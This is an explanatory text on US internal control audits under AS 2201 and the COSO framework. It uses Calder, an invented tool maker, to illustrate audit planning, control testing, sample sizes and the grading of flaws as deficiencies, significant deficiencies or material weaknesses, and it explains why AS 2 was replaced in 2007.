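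The SEC never really answered the point about consistency. Its 2003 release states that COSO's framework satisfies the criteria without going through them one by one. An obvious test would be to give several audit teams the same file and compare their verdicts, but the SEC cited no such test. In COSO's own worked example, managers treat three flaws in ethics procedures as a major deficiency and the board's missing paperwork as a minor one. That seems sensible, but the example gives no rule that would lead another team to the same result.

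COSO's defenders reply that judgment is unavoidable. COSO intends the framework for organizations of every size and type, and accepts that a small company's controls may be less formal. A rule requiring four people to handle each payment would be easy for a large bank to follow but impossible for a company with two finance employees. The SEC likewise wrote that evaluation methods should vary from company to company, and SEC (2007) later gave managers considerable freedom to decide what evidence was adequate in low-risk areas. The PCAOB guide points out that accounting rules also lack purely numerical tests and require professional judgment.

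This is a good reply to the demand for scores. Someone would still have to decide whether a company's integrity deserved 40 points or 60, and the total would look more precise than it was. Some people feared the opposite error, and Marks (2013) reported in *SOX* that they were lamenting the "checklist-approach" they saw in drafts of the revised framework.

The reply is less convincing on whether different teams will reach similar verdicts. Managers looked elsewhere for the precision that COSO lacked. In the CFO poll, 28% said they had based their work at least partly on AS 2, which the PCAOB had written for auditors. One finance executive told the magazine that "the biggest factor is pleasing your external auditors". That may well make management's and the auditor's assessments agree, but only because managers are trying to predict the auditor's answer, so the agreement is weak evidence about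 the controls.

The SEC's bar on material weaknesses also set how serious a flaw must be for controls to fail, which the 1992 COSO framework did not do. This threshold works reasonably well for Principle 11. If a former employee's login can still release payments, an auditor can find out how large those payments could be and whether another control would catch them. It is much harder to estimate how likely a lack of ethics training is to cause a material error in the accounts. The criteria are therefore least precise about the conduct of top managers, who are best placed to falsify the accounts.

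## How does an auditor carry out a control audit?

The COSO framework describes effective controls, and AS 2201 sets out how an auditor finds out whether a company has them. The standard prescribes a top-down approach, in which the auditor starts with the accounts and the risks facing the whole company, then works down to the individual controls worth testing. The PCAOB notes that the auditor should think in this order but may do the work in a different one. Small amendments to the standard take effect on December 15, 2026, the same day as a new PCAOB standard on audit firms' own quality control.

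The example in this section is Calder, an invented company that makes power tools and sells them through 400 retailers. It has five locations, annual revenue of $1 billion and annual pre-tax profit of $60 million. Its fiscal year ends on December 31. Rebates to retailers that buy enough tools cost Calder $40 million a year.

### Planning

The auditor begins by asking what is complicated at the company, what has changed, and what went wrong in earlier years. Each retailer negotiates its own rebate terms with Calder, so the company has hundreds of contracts to apply correctly. It also moved its rebate calculations to new software in April.

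The auditor sets materiality at $3 million, which is 5% of pre-tax profit. This is 0.3% of Calder's revenue but 7.5% of its rebates. If Calder failed to record one dollar in every thirteen of the rebates it owed retailers, its profit would be materially wrong.

Because several smaller errors can add up to $3 million, an auditor may use a lower threshold when deciding which accounts to examine. OMB (2005), a White House budget office guide for federal agencies assessing their own controls, gives an example with overall materiality of $10 million and a planning threshold of $7 million. The same proportion would give Calder a planning threshold of $2.1 million.

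People disagree about how far to lower the threshold, because each reduction brings more accounts into the audit and adds work. Richards (2006), then president of the Institute of Internal Auditors, complained to the SEC that one audit firm was including accounts as small as 40% of materiality without any qualitative reason. At Calder, that would mean including accounts as small as $1.2 million.

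The auditor also considers fraud, which controls are usually more likely to miss than honest error. The standard directs attention to areas where managers can most easily override the rules, such as unusual transactions, late ledger entries, related-party dealings and important estimates. For example, Calder must estimate at year-end how much it owes retailers in unpaid rebates, and an executive whose bonus depends on profit would gain from a low estimate.

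### Company-wide controls

The auditor next looks at entity-level controls, which operate across the company. The standard requires the auditor to evaluate both the control environment, including the integrity of top managers and the vigilance of the audit committee, and the process that turns the ledger into published accounts at the end of each period.

Some company-wide controls affect the accounts only indirectly. A code of conduct may make staff more honest, but it will not catch an error in a rebate. Others compare figures and can catch errors directly, if they are precise enough.

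Suppose Calder's chief financial officer compares rebates with the forecast every month and investigates any gap above $500,000. An error of $400,000 a month would never trigger an investigation, but would add up to $4.8 million in a year. The auditor may be able to do somewhat less testing elsewhere because of this review, but can't rely on it alone.

Calder's payroll review is more precise. Each month, headquarters uses each location's staff list and pay rates to work out what its payroll should be, and investigates if the actual figure differs by more than $20,000. Even if all five locations were off by just under $20,000 in the same direction every month, the total error would stay below $1.2 million a year. If this review works, the auditor doesn't need to test any other control over the risk that total payroll is materially wrong.

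### Which accounts, and what could go wrong?

An account is significant if there is a reasonable possibility that it contains a material misstatement. The auditor must judge this as if the company had no controls. Otherwise, the auditor could use an untested control to justify skipping the account it protects.

For each significant account, the auditor then works out which of the claims it makes, called assertions, could plausibly be materially wrong. The standard lists five kinds, which for Calder's rebates would be:

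- **Existence or occurrence:** the recorded rebates relate to real purchases.
- **Completeness:** Calder has recorded every rebate it owes.
- **Valuation or allocation:** the amounts are right and fall in the right year.
- **Rights and obligations:** Calder really does owe the money.
- **Presentation and disclosure:** the accounts describe the rebates properly.

The auditor worries most about completeness and valuation here, because omitting or underestimating rebates would raise reported profit. Occurrence matters too, since an employee could invent a rebate and share the money with an accomplice at a retailer.

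The auditor asks what could go wrong with each of these claims. A salesperson might promise an extra rebate by email and never tell the finance department. Someone might enter 3% in the software when the contract specifies 5%. The software might count goods that the retailer later returned.

The size of an account matters, but an auditor can't always ignore a small balance. The auditor can leave out Calder's $600,000 of prepaid insurance, because the amount is easy to establish from the policies and unlikely to be far off. But the auditor can't safely leave out a $1 million warranty liability, because the true figure might be $5 million if a popular drill has a faulty battery.

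The auditor bases these choices on the whole company's accounts and then decides which locations to visit. Headquarters is essential because it handles rebates and payroll and prepares the accounts. The two factories hold most of the stock, so the auditor tests controls there as well. A regional warehouse carries less risk, so the auditor first considers whether headquarters' monitoring of its stock counts provides enough evidence. The fifth location is a showroom with $1 million of sales and little stock. The auditor leaves it out after confirming that its staff cannot agree rebates or make entries in the company's main ledger.

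### Following one rebate through the company

To check this picture of the risks, the auditor often performs a walkthrough, which means following a single transaction from its start until it reaches the financial records. The auditor uses the same documents and software as the staff. At each important step, the auditor asks the people involved what they are supposed to do and what they do in practice.

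At Calder, the auditor picks one retailer's rebate for June and traces it from the signed contract through the rates entered in the software, the June sales data, the calculation, the approval and the payment to the ledger. The auditor compares the rate in the software with the contract and recalculates the rebate.

The auditor should ask about more than the transaction being tested. The June rebate may be correct, but when the auditor asks how finance learns about special offers, a clerk says that sales managers "usually" mention them. This suggests that finance may not hear about every offer, a gap that the June paperwork could not reveal. The auditor then looks for a control that covers the gap and finds that each sales manager must sign a quarterly list of all promises made to retailers.

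Because walkthroughs require a lot of judgment, the auditor must either perform them or directly supervise the people who do. A walkthrough is usually enough to test a control's design. For a low-risk control, it may also provide enough evidence about whether the control works in practice, but a single June rebate is little evidence about the other 4,800 or so rebate payments that Calder makes in a year.

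### Choosing the controls

The auditor tests only enough good controls to cover each important risk. Companies often call these key controls. If two controls address the same risk, the auditor can usually test either and ignore the other.

| Control at Calder | Tested? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finance compares newly entered rebate terms with signed contracts | Yes | One wrong rate affects every later rebate to that retailer |
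| Software calculates the rebates | Yes | All $40 million depends on it |
| A second person approves each rebate payment | Yes | Can stop false or inflated claims |
| Sales managers list their promises to retailers | Yes | Finance has no other reliable way to learn of side deals |
| The controller, who heads the accounting staff, reviews the year-end rebate estimate | Yes | The estimate needs judgment, and managers may want it low |
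| Staff match shipments with invoices | Yes | Can catch sales recorded without a delivery |
| Headquarters compares payroll with staff lists and pay rates | Yes | Precise enough to catch a material error |
| The sales department spot-checks rebate payments | No | Duplicates the second person's approval |
| Supervisors approve time sheets | No | The payroll comparison already covers the risk |
| Two people count the petty cash | No | Petty cash could not be materially wrong |

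The auditor gives an opinion on the controls as a whole and need not gather enough evidence to vouch for each one, so leaving out a control does not mean that the auditor thinks it works. Calder's time sheets, for example, might be badly kept, and the auditor might not discover this.

### Four kinds of evidence

The auditor tests both the design and the operation of each chosen control. The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily provide, from least to most:

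1. **Inquiry:** the auditor asks the person who approves rebates what she checks.
2. **Observation:** the auditor watches her approve some.
3. **Inspection:** the auditor examines the approval records and the documents attached to them.
4. **Re-performance:** the auditor compares the same claims with the contracts and sales records, and sees whether the approver reached the right answer.

An auditor can never conclude from inquiry alone that a control works, because the approver may describe the official procedure rather than her own habits, or may have something to hide. Observation is better, but people tend to be more careful when an auditor is watching. An electronic approval shows that she clicked a button but doesn't show whether she read the claim.

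Even re-performance gives weak evidence if every claim in the sample was correct, because a careless approver would have passed them all too. Claims the approver rejected or sent back are particularly useful.

Some controls leave few records. For example, there may be no document showing how top managers treat bad news, so the auditor has to combine interviews with observation and any other available evidence.

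### How many items does the auditor test?

AS 2201 requires auditors to gather more evidence for riskier controls, but it does not specify sample sizes. A control's risk depends on how likely it is to fail and whether a failure could lead to a material weakness. A control is riskier if it requires difficult judgments, the related account has a history of errors, or someone new has just started performing it.

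Audit firms turn this into numbers in their own manuals. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* (2023), by the FRC, the British audit regulator, compared the methods of seven large firms, including the Big Four. These firms mostly follow global methods, so the figures are a reasonable guide to American practice, although they come from ordinary audits in Britain. The review has no figure for daily controls, so the one below comes from *Sampling theory*, a page by Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software.

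| How often the control operates | Typical minimum sample | Control at Calder | Items tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several times a day | 10–60 | Approval of rebate payments | 25 |
| Daily | 30 | Matching shipments with invoices | 30 |
| Weekly | 4–11 | Comparing new rebate terms with contracts | 8 |
| Monthly | 2–4 | Payroll comparison | 3 |
| Quarterly | 1–3 | Sales managers' lists of promises | 2 |
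| Yearly | Only one exists | Review of the rebate estimate | 1 |

The range of sample sizes for the most frequent controls is wide because firms use the smallest samples when risk is low and they need little assurance, and the largest in cases such as when they rely on a single control for an assertion. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed six large firms and found a similar spread. Firms typically planned for no failures in the sample and wanted 90–95% confidence that the control's true failure rate was below a limit of 5–10%, which requires 22 to 59 items.

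If a control fails a fraction *p* of the time, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a control that fails 10% of the time, the chance of 22 clean items is just under 10%. An auditor who sees 22 clean items can therefore claim 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%.

If the auditor finds no failures in a sample of 25 of Calder's rebate approvals, they can be 90% confident that fewer than about 9% of payments missed a proper approval. A control that fails 5% of the time would still pass this test more than a quarter of the time. Wolters Kluwer warns that a clean sample often does not mean that the control worked every time. But a payment that skips approval may still be correct. If 9% of Calder's rebates by value went unapproved, that would be $3.6 million, and most of those claims might be genuine.

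The calculation also assumes a random sample. Five of the six firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed let auditors pick items haphazardly, which means without a system but trying to avoid bias. Only one of those five required a larger sample to compensate. The FRC found audit files in which the team had recorded its selection as random but had chosen items haphazardly. One of the seven firms did not base its control samples on a statistical model, and some others struggled at first to explain how theirs worked. The sample sizes are therefore better seen as conventions with some statistical support than as precise measures of confidence.

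Now suppose that one of the 25 rebate payments has no second approval. The auditor can no longer draw the original conclusion, because with one failure in 25, the upper limit on the failure rate at 90% confidence rises to about 15%. According to Christensen and colleagues, auditors have three options:

- They can test more items.
- They can look for another control that covers the same risk.
- They can conclude that the control has failed, judge how serious that is, and check more of the figures themselves.

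Two of the surveyed firms allow auditors to double the sample and accept the control if no more failures appear. This weakens the test slightly, since a control that fails 10% of the time would pass about 9% of the time, compared with 7% if the auditor had to stop at 25. Another firm said it typically does not expand the sample, because it expects to find further failures. At Calder, the auditor tests another 25 payments, finds no more failures and accepts the control.

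### Controls inside software

Sampling makes less sense for a fully automated control, which processes all rebates of one type the same way until someone changes the program or its data. Calder's auditor therefore tests one rebate of each type, including one with returned goods, and recalculates the results.

This works only if the company controls its software properly. OMB distinguishes application controls from general controls. Application controls check data as it enters, passes through and leaves a particular program. General controls, the subject of COSO's Principle 11, include limits on access and program changes, separation of duties among technical staff, and plans for keeping systems running after a breakdown. If any programmer at Calder could alter the rebate formula without approval, a correct calculation in June would be poor evidence that the calculation was still correct in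 December.

When the general controls are sound, the auditor can test an automated control once and, in later years, confirm that nobody has changed it instead of repeating the test. This is called benchmarking. Calder's program for matching supplier invoices with orders has not changed since last year, so it is a good candidate. The rebate software is new and needs a full test.

Benchmarking can fail even when the program stays the same. The rebate formula depends on a table of rates, and someone could change the table without changing the formula. The business can also change. The PCAOB gives the example of a control designed for positive amounts, which would stop working if negative amounts began to appear. The auditor must therefore repeat the full test from time to time.

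The auditor must also check any company report used in the tests. If Calder's list of rebate payments leaves out the improper ones, even a random sample from it will miss them. The FRC says an auditor can check such a report by testing the controls over how the system produces it or by comparing some of its entries with the underlying records. For the payments list, Calder's auditor would also compare the total with the ledger.

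Many companies pay another firm to run part of their accounting. Suppose Calder uses an outside payroll service. Calder's auditor can rely on a report by the payroll service's own auditor only if the report includes tests of whether the controls worked, not just a description of them. If those tests ended in September, Calder's auditor must ask what changed afterward and may need more evidence. Calder must also operate any controls that the payroll service expects of its customers, such as checking the list of employees before each pay run.

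### When can the auditor use other people's work?

Calder's internal auditors have probably tested many of the same controls already. The outside auditor may use their work, as well as tests by other employees or by consultants working for management or the audit committee, depending on how competent and objective those people are. Competence cannot make up for a lack of objectivity, or objectivity for a lack of competence. For example, the auditor should not rely on the rebate staff's tests of their own department, even though they may understand rebates better than anyone.

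The auditor should also rely less on internal auditors' work as the risk increases. The auditor might accept their tests of shipments at the second factory, where the work is routine. For the year-end rebate estimate, the auditor should do more of the testing personally, because the estimate involves judgment and gives executives an opportunity to raise reported profit.

Sharing work can also reduce disruption to staff. Richards complained that at some companies, four groups in turn tested the same controls: the managers responsible for them, a Sarbanes-Oxley project office, the internal auditors and the outside auditor.

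### From autumn to year-end

The auditor's opinion is on the company's controls as of December 31, but leaving all the testing until then would give the auditor little time to finish and the company no time to fix any problems. Richards recommended that managers test all their key controls by midyear and that outside auditors do much of their testing early in the third quarter.

If Calder's auditor tests rebate approvals through September, the auditor needs further evidence for October to December. Accountants call this step roll-forward. The amount of evidence needed depends on the risk of the control, the strength of the earlier evidence, the length of the gap and the chance that something has changed. For a low-risk control that nobody has altered, asking staff may be enough. The standard allows inquiry alone only during roll-forward, when the auditor has already tested the control properly.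 For the rebate approvals, the auditor examines several more payments from the last quarter.

A company has to repair a control early enough for the auditor to test it before year-end. If Calder fixes a monthly control in November, it may run only twice before year-end, and two is the bottom of the usual range for a sample. A quarterly control repaired then will run only once, and the auditor has to decide whether that is enough to show that the repair worked.

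The April software change affects the two audits differently. The auditor can ignore the old rebate program when judging Calder's controls as of December 31. But the old program processed the January to March rebates, which are part of the year's accounts, so the auditor must either test it too or check the first-quarter figures more thoroughly.

Some controls can only be tested after the year ends. The controller reviews the rebate estimate in January, when the December sales are known, so the auditor tests that review in January or later.

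In later years, the auditor can use the results of earlier audits and may be able to test less where those results were good and little has changed. The auditor should still vary the timing and type of tests so that Calder's staff can't predict which payments or locations will be tested.

### Reaching an opinion

At the end, the auditor considers all the evidence, including the tests of controls, errors found while checking the accounts, and the year's internal audit reports. The auditor then grades any flaws by severity. If Calder has no material weakness, the auditor gives a clean opinion on its controls.

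What the auditor learns after year-end can still change the report. Suppose the auditor learns in February that a sales manager had been hiding rebate promises since October. The problem existed on December 31, so if it amounts to a material weakness, the opinion must be adverse. If instead most of the finance staff resigned in January, the controls could still have been effective at year-end, but the auditor would describe the resignations in the report if they materially affected the controls.

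The auditor can give an opinion only if nobody has restricted the work. Suppose Calder's managers refuse to let the auditor see the sales department's emails or ask retailers about their rebate terms, and the auditor has no other way to test for side deals. The auditor must then either withdraw from the audit or issue a disclaimer, a statement that gives no opinion on the controls. The same applies if managers refuse to sign a letter confirming, among other things, that they have told the auditor about every deficiency they found.

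The auditor cannot give an opinion on everything except rebates, because managers could then keep the auditor away from their worst controls and still obtain a mostly favorable report. The disclaimer must state its reasons and must not list the tests the auditor completed, since a long list might distract readers from the missing opinion. If the auditor has already found a material weakness, the disclaimer must describe it, so a company cannot hide a known weakness by cutting the audit short.

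## How is a flaw graded as a deficiency, a significant deficiency or a material weakness?

The auditor must grade every flaw in the controls that comes to light during the audit, and managers must grade the flaws they know of for their own assessment. Of the three grades, only the worst changes the published verdict. PCAOB rules define them as follows:

- **Deficiency:** the design or operation of a control does not allow staff, in the normal course of their work, to prevent or detect misstatements in time.
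- **Significant deficiency:** one or more deficiencies that are less severe than a material weakness, but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting.
- **Material weakness:** one or more deficiencies that leave a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect, in time, a material misstatement of the annual or quarterly accounts.

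The auditor has to plan the audit so as to find material weaknesses, but need not go looking for anything milder.

### Likelihood and size

Severity depends on how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and on how large that misstatement could be.

The PCAOB took its scale of likelihood from an accounting rule on uncertain losses, such as those from lawsuits. Under that rule, a future event is "probable" if it is likely, "remote" if the chance is slight, and "reasonably possible" if it falls in between. A "reasonable possibility" includes both probable and reasonably possible events. SEC guidance lets managers decide whether a flaw creates a reasonable possibility of a misstatement without putting a percentage on the likelihood, and the PCAOB lets auditors do the same. Two auditors could therefore agree on all the facts about a flaw but disagree about whether a 10% chance is slight.

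A misstatement is more likely if the account depends on judgment, if someone could easily steal the asset, or if no other control overlaps with the flawed one. To judge how large the misstatement could be, the auditor looks at the total of the transactions exposed to the flaw, including the volume expected in future periods. A company can't usually overstate an account by more than the amount it has recorded, but an understatement can be larger. If the ledger shows $2 million of unpaid rebates, the true figure can be at most $2 million lower, but it could be $6 million higher. Small errors are often more likely than large ones, so the auditor can't simply assume the worst case.

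An error that has already come to light is only a clue to severity, because the next one may be much bigger.

### Two missed months at Calder

Suppose that in the following year Calder, the invented tool maker, has an accountant check each month's recorded rebates against retailers' purchases and contract rates. This check replaces the chief financial officer's monthly comparison of rebates to the forecast. Calder still owes $40 million of rebates a year, or about $3.3 million a month, and the auditor still sets materiality at $3 million.

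The auditor samples three months and finds no check for November. The auditor then looks at the other nine and finds that July is missing too. A random sample of three would have missed both gaps more than half the time. The accountant was on leave in both months and nobody covered for them. In July, the rebate software also failed to send one batch of rebates to the ledger, which overstated profit by $0.2 million until the auditor noticed.

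A control can be effective without working every time, but two failures in twelve are too many for this one. The flaw also exists on December 31, the date the opinion covers, because Calder still has no stand-in. It is therefore at least a deficiency.

The auditor has to consider what else could have gone wrong in a month without a check, even though Calder's actual error of $0.2 million is only a fifteenth of materiality. The software has already dropped one batch. If it dropped a whole month's rebates, the error would be $3.3 million, which is material. The auditor judges the chance of this to be more than slight.

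The grade now depends on whether another control, called a compensating control, would catch the error. A compensating control reduces the severity of a flaw only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a material misstatement. Suppose that every quarter, before Calder publishes its results, the controller compares year-to-date rebates with an estimate based on total sales.

| The controller investigates gaps above | A missing month ($3.3 million) | Largest error that could slip through | Grade |
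|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Goes unnoticed | Just under $5 million | Material weakness |
| $1 million | Stands out | Just under $1 million | Probably a significant deficiency |

In the first case, the review would catch only errors well above materiality, so it does not help. In the second, it limits any undetected error to a third of materiality, provided the auditor has tested the review and found that it works. The choice between a deficiency and a significant deficiency is then a matter of judgment. Calder's audit committee would probably want to know that the company's software loses data and that nobody covers for a key accountant. The auditor's discovery of the missing batch can't count as a compensating control, because the auditor is not part of Calder's controls.

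An appendix to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2* grades a similar flaw in the same way. In its example, a company's policy requires monthly reconciliations of the accounts between its business units, but nobody makes sure they happen. The flaw is a significant deficiency if the individual transactions are small and managers investigate large differences every month. It is a material weakness if the transactions are often material, large differences have built up and there is no back-up check.

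A material weakness can concern the quarterly accounts as well as the annual ones, which complicates the second grading at Calder. Five percent of one quarter's profit there is only $750,000, so by that measure even the $1 million review could miss a material misstatement. When the PCAOB revised its definition, most of the commenters who raised the issue of quarterly accounts wanted to drop the reference to them, partly because nobody had issued guidance on quarterly materiality. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) kept the reference to match the SEC's definition.

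### Adding flaws together

Several modest flaws can together amount to a material weakness if they affect the same account, the same claim about that account or the same component of internal control.

Suppose Calder has the $1 million review, but two sales managers also failed to sign their quarterly lists of promises to retailers. The auditor thinks this could leave up to $2.5 million of rebates unrecorded. The controller's estimate uses the contract rates, so the review can't detect a side deal. Neither flaw alone would allow a material error, but together they could leave almost $3.5 million of rebates unrecorded. If there is a reasonable possibility of a combined error above $3 million, Calder has a material weakness.

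In one PCAOB example, a company has three significant deficiencies that together are a material weakness: poor separation of duties over access to a computer system, some wrongly recorded transactions and late reconciliations of the accounts affected. In another, a bank has three significant deficiencies in its controls over loan losses and interest income. Together they are a material weakness, partly because the bank's loans have grown quickly and will probably keep growing.

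### Warning signs

The auditor should also watch for four indicators of a material weakness:

- Senior managers have committed fraud, even if the amount is immaterial.
- The company has restated earlier accounts to correct a material misstatement.
- The auditor has found a material misstatement in this year's accounts that the company's controls would not have caught.
- The audit committee oversees financial reporting and controls ineffectively.

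The first indicator applies whatever the amount, because senior managers can override other people's controls. If Calder's chief financial officer faked $3,000 of travel expenses, the accounts would barely change, but the auditor would have to wonder what else the same person had approved.

Beyond the arithmetic, the auditor must also consider whether the flaw might stop "prudent officials" from concluding that they have reasonable assurance about the company's records. If so, the auditor should treat it as another indicator of a material weakness.

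An indicator alone does not determine a flaw's grade. The PCAOB warned in 2007 that auditors should not use the list of indicators as a checklist, and that a flaw not on it can still be a material weakness. A few commenters had wanted to remove the list because they thought auditors were missing weaknesses that were not on it.

### What changed in 2007

The definitions in AS 2, which the SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004) reproduces, had different wording.

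| | AS 2 (2004) | Since 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood needed for a material weakness** | "More than remote" | "Reasonable possibility" |
| **Significant deficiency** | More than a remote likelihood of missing an error that is "more than inconsequential" | Less severe than a material weakness, but deserves the attention of those overseeing financial reporting |
| **Indicators** | Eight "strong indicators", each at least a significant deficiency | Four indicators, with no automatic grade |
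| **Prudent officials test** | A flaw that would deny them reasonable assurance is at least a significant deficiency | A flaw that might do so is an indicator of a material weakness |

The PCAOB replaced "more than remote" with "reasonable possibility" in its definition of a material weakness, but acknowledged that both phrases describe the same threshold. Under the accounting rule, anything more than remote is either reasonably possible or probable. The PCAOB changed the wording because some companies and auditors had read "more than remote" as much less likely than a reasonable possibility, and so had graded flaws too harshly. In its 2006 proposal, quoted by Compliance Week, it predicted that the weaknesses auditors identified would now be the most important ones. Commenters disagreed about whether the new phrase would save any work.

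The definition of a significant deficiency changed more. Under AS 2, an error was inconsequential only if a reasonable person would conclude that it was clearly immaterial, even after allowing for other undetected errors. An error of almost $1 million at Calder would be hard to call inconsequential, so the missed checks would have been a significant deficiency even with the better review. Today the auditor can ask whether the audit committee needs to know about the flaw. This takes less analysis but probably makes grades less consistent between auditors.

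Removing four strong indicators did not necessarily make the test more lenient. The PCAOB dropped one of them, an ineffective control environment, because it thought such a flaw was better described as a material weakness in itself. The indicator for restatements did become narrower, since AS 2 covered the correction of any misstatement in earlier accounts and the current rule covers only material misstatements.

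The effect of the new wording is hard to isolate because the rest of the audit standard changed at the same time. The SEC also added the definition of a material weakness to its own rules in 2007, so managers and auditors now apply the same definition.

### Who has to be told?

| Grade | What the auditor does | What management does | Can controls be "effective"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deficiency** | Writes to management, and informs the audit committee of having done so | Tells the auditor | Yes |
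| **Significant deficiency** | Also writes to the audit committee | Tells the auditor and the audit committee | Yes |
| **Material weakness** | Writes to management and the audit committee, and publishes an adverse opinion | Also discloses it in the annual report | No |

Investors therefore do not normally learn about significant deficiencies. The auditor is also not allowed to tell them that there were none, because the audit is not thorough enough to find them all.

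Effective controls give reasonable assurance, which under AS 2 meant that the chance of missing a material misstatement was remote. A material weakness exists when that chance is more than remote, so a company with even one cannot have its controls judged effective, however good its other controls are.

The drawback is that Calder, with two missed checks, would get the same verdict of ineffective controls as a company whose whole finance department was incompetent. The SEC therefore encourages managers to explain the cause of each weakness, its effect on the accounts and their plans for fixing it, and to say which weaknesses affect the whole system. If managers leave a material weakness out of their report, the auditor must describe it in the audit report and point out the omission.

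SEC staff also compare a company's repair plan with the weakness it disclosed. According to Deloitte's *3.6 Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, a guide to the staff's comments on company filings, they have noticed that some plans are broader than the disclosed weakness, which may mean that the real weakness is wider or that the company has another one it hasn't reported. If Calder announced that it was replacing its entire accounting staff because of two missed rebate checks, investors would have reason to ask whether it had other problems.

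### When the company fixes the weakness

If a company fixes a weakness only after year-end, the conclusion for that year stands. If the fix materially affects the controls, the company must disclose it in its next quarterly report, but the auditor does not normally give another opinion on the controls until the next annual audit. SEC staff have questioned companies that reported a material weakness, later declared their disclosure controls effective, and said nothing had changed in between.

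A company that does not want to wait can pay for a separate opinion on whether the weakness still exists. The PCAOB has had a standard for this since February 2006. Under the current version, *AS 6115*, the work is voluntary and covers only weaknesses that an auditor has already described in a control audit report. Managers must accept responsibility for the controls, assess the repair using the same framework as before, document their evidence, and publish their own written report alongside the auditor's.

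Suppose Calder reports a material weakness at December 31. In February, it trains a second accountant and changes its software so that nobody can close a month's books without a completed rebate check. Managers then state their objective that every rebate Calder owes reaches the ledger in the right month. The auditor tests the checks for March through June and gives an opinion as of June 30 that the weakness no longer exists. The auditor could have tested a daily control sooner, but testing a check that is part of closing the books usually has to wait for the end of a period.

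That opinion covers only the rebate weakness, and other controls may have deteriorated since December. The method also suits narrow problems better than broad ones. A weakness such as senior managers tolerating dishonesty affects so many objectives that managers and the auditor may be unable to list them all. The PCAOB advises leaving such cases to the annual audit.

### The temptation to grade low

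The audit committee gets a letter about a significant deficiency, but if the flaw is slightly worse, it is a material weakness and the company must announce that its controls are ineffective. Managers make the first assessment of flaws in a system they are responsible for, so they have a reason to grade a flaw as a significant deficiency rather than a material weakness.

Calder's managers could argue that the software is unlikely to fail again, that the controller would have noticed a missing month whatever the official threshold, or that the problem affected only one batch in July. An auditor who has to rely on judgment may find these arguments hard to refute.

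SEC staff have objected to similar reasoning. They have asked companies for the maximum amount exposed to a flaw and how the companies calculated it. They have also asked companies that disclosed many deficiencies but no material weakness how serious the flaws were in combination. One letter that Deloitte reproduces went to a company that had a significant deficiency because it lacked "the appropriate resources" for risk assessment. The staff asked how the company knew that this could lead only to an immaterial error in one type of revenue. A finance team with too few people could presumably make mistakes elsewhere.

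Managers can also play down the error itself. If an error in earlier accounts is material, the company must restate them, which is an indicator of a material weakness. If the error is immaterial to those accounts, the company can make a quieter correction known as a "little r" restatement. *Restatements* (2022) reports that the SEC's acting chief accountant, Munter (2022), wrote in *Assessing Materiality* that some companies' analyses "appear to be biased" toward finding errors immaterial. He also reminded companies that even an immaterial error can reveal a material weakness.

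"Little r" corrections rose from 35% of all restatements in 2005 to 76% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Top SEC accountant continues focus on materiality assessment of financial reporting errors*. Companies may have been increasingly playing down their errors, or better controls and audits may have been leaving fewer large errors to correct, and the figures don't show which.

Auditors sometimes overrule managers' grades, which limits how far managers can understate a flaw. Even so, some commenters told the PCAOB in 2007 that many material weaknesses came to light only when someone discovered a material misstatement. Auditors may have missed these flaws earlier, or found them and accepted a lower grade. Once a material error has occurred, it is much harder to argue that the chance of one was remote.

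## Why was the first audit standard replaced after three years?

The PCAOB adopted AS 2 in March 2004 and the SEC approved it in June. It applied to larger companies whose fiscal years ended on or after November 15, so auditors had five months between SEC approval and the first year-end it covered. *The Auditor's Guide to Understanding PCAOB Auditing Standard No. 2* (Ramos and West, 2004) called the standard "long, complex, and nuanced" and warned auditors that many of its procedures would be new to them and difficult to carry out.

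Three years later, the PCAOB concluded that control audits had improved financial reporting but cost more than expected, and that auditors had sometimes done more work than an effective audit needed. It replaced AS 2 with AS 5, which is still in force as AS 2201.

Companies had predicted high costs when the PCAOB published a draft of AS 2 in 2003. The PCAOB replied in *Background and Basis for Conclusions*, an appendix to the final standard, that most of the cost would come from companies' own work on their controls rather than from the auditor's work.

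### What did AS 2 require?

One dispute was over how many of a company's locations the auditor had to test. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *PCAOB Proposes Complete Overhaul of Auditing Standards for Internal Control Audits* (2006), AS 2's rules on locations focused on coverage, and the PCAOB proposed to refocus them on risk. Coverage is the share of the company's business that the tested locations account for.

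Suppose a retailer has 50 shops of equal size and a headquarters that negotiates the leases and prepares the accounts. An auditor would have to visit 30 shops to cover 60% of sales, testing the same till procedures at each. Yet each shop makes only 2% of the sales, so a serious error is more likely to come from headquarters. An auditor guided by risk would spend more time there and visit only a few shops.

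AS 2 also required auditors to test the controls over some accounts because of their size. Its example, in the text the SEC published, is fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. An auditor auditing only the financial statements might treat a large balance as low-risk if few transactions affected it, and just check the figures. In a control audit, the balance was significant because it was material, so the auditor also had to test the controls over it. If a company's business units had different managers and accounting processes, the auditor had to consider each unit's accounts separately.

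The auditor also had to perform at least one walkthrough for every major class of transactions. Shop sales and online sales, for example, counted as two classes if both were significant. The draft had required walkthroughs for all types of transactions, which some commenters said would mean an "overwhelming and unreasonable number" of them.

Outside auditors had to do the walkthroughs themselves. Several commenters argued that a company's internal auditors would do them better because they understood the business, while outside auditors would struggle. The PCAOB replied that auditors who knew too little about the company to follow a transaction had the greatest need to do a walkthrough.

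A broader rule limited how far auditors could rely on other people's tests by requiring the auditor's own work to supply the "principal evidence" for the opinion. Auditors also could not use others' work to reduce their own work on the control environment. Investors and auditors generally supported the principal evidence rule, but some commenters blamed it for excessive costs. The PCAOB had some reason to be strict, because federal bank regulators had told it that auditors working under the 1991 bank law tended to rely too heavily on management's work. But nobody could measure exactly when the auditor's own evidence became the principal evidence, and the PCAOB left that to judgment.

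Many companies hoped that the audit would shrink after the first year. Some suggested running a full set of tests in the first year and then testing any control that had not changed much more lightly. The PCAOB refused, writing that "each year's audit must stand on its own." An employee who performed a check well last year might have become complacent or distracted since, even if nothing else at the company had changed. Some who agreed with the PCAOB compared the companies' idea to checking what customers owed only once every few years.

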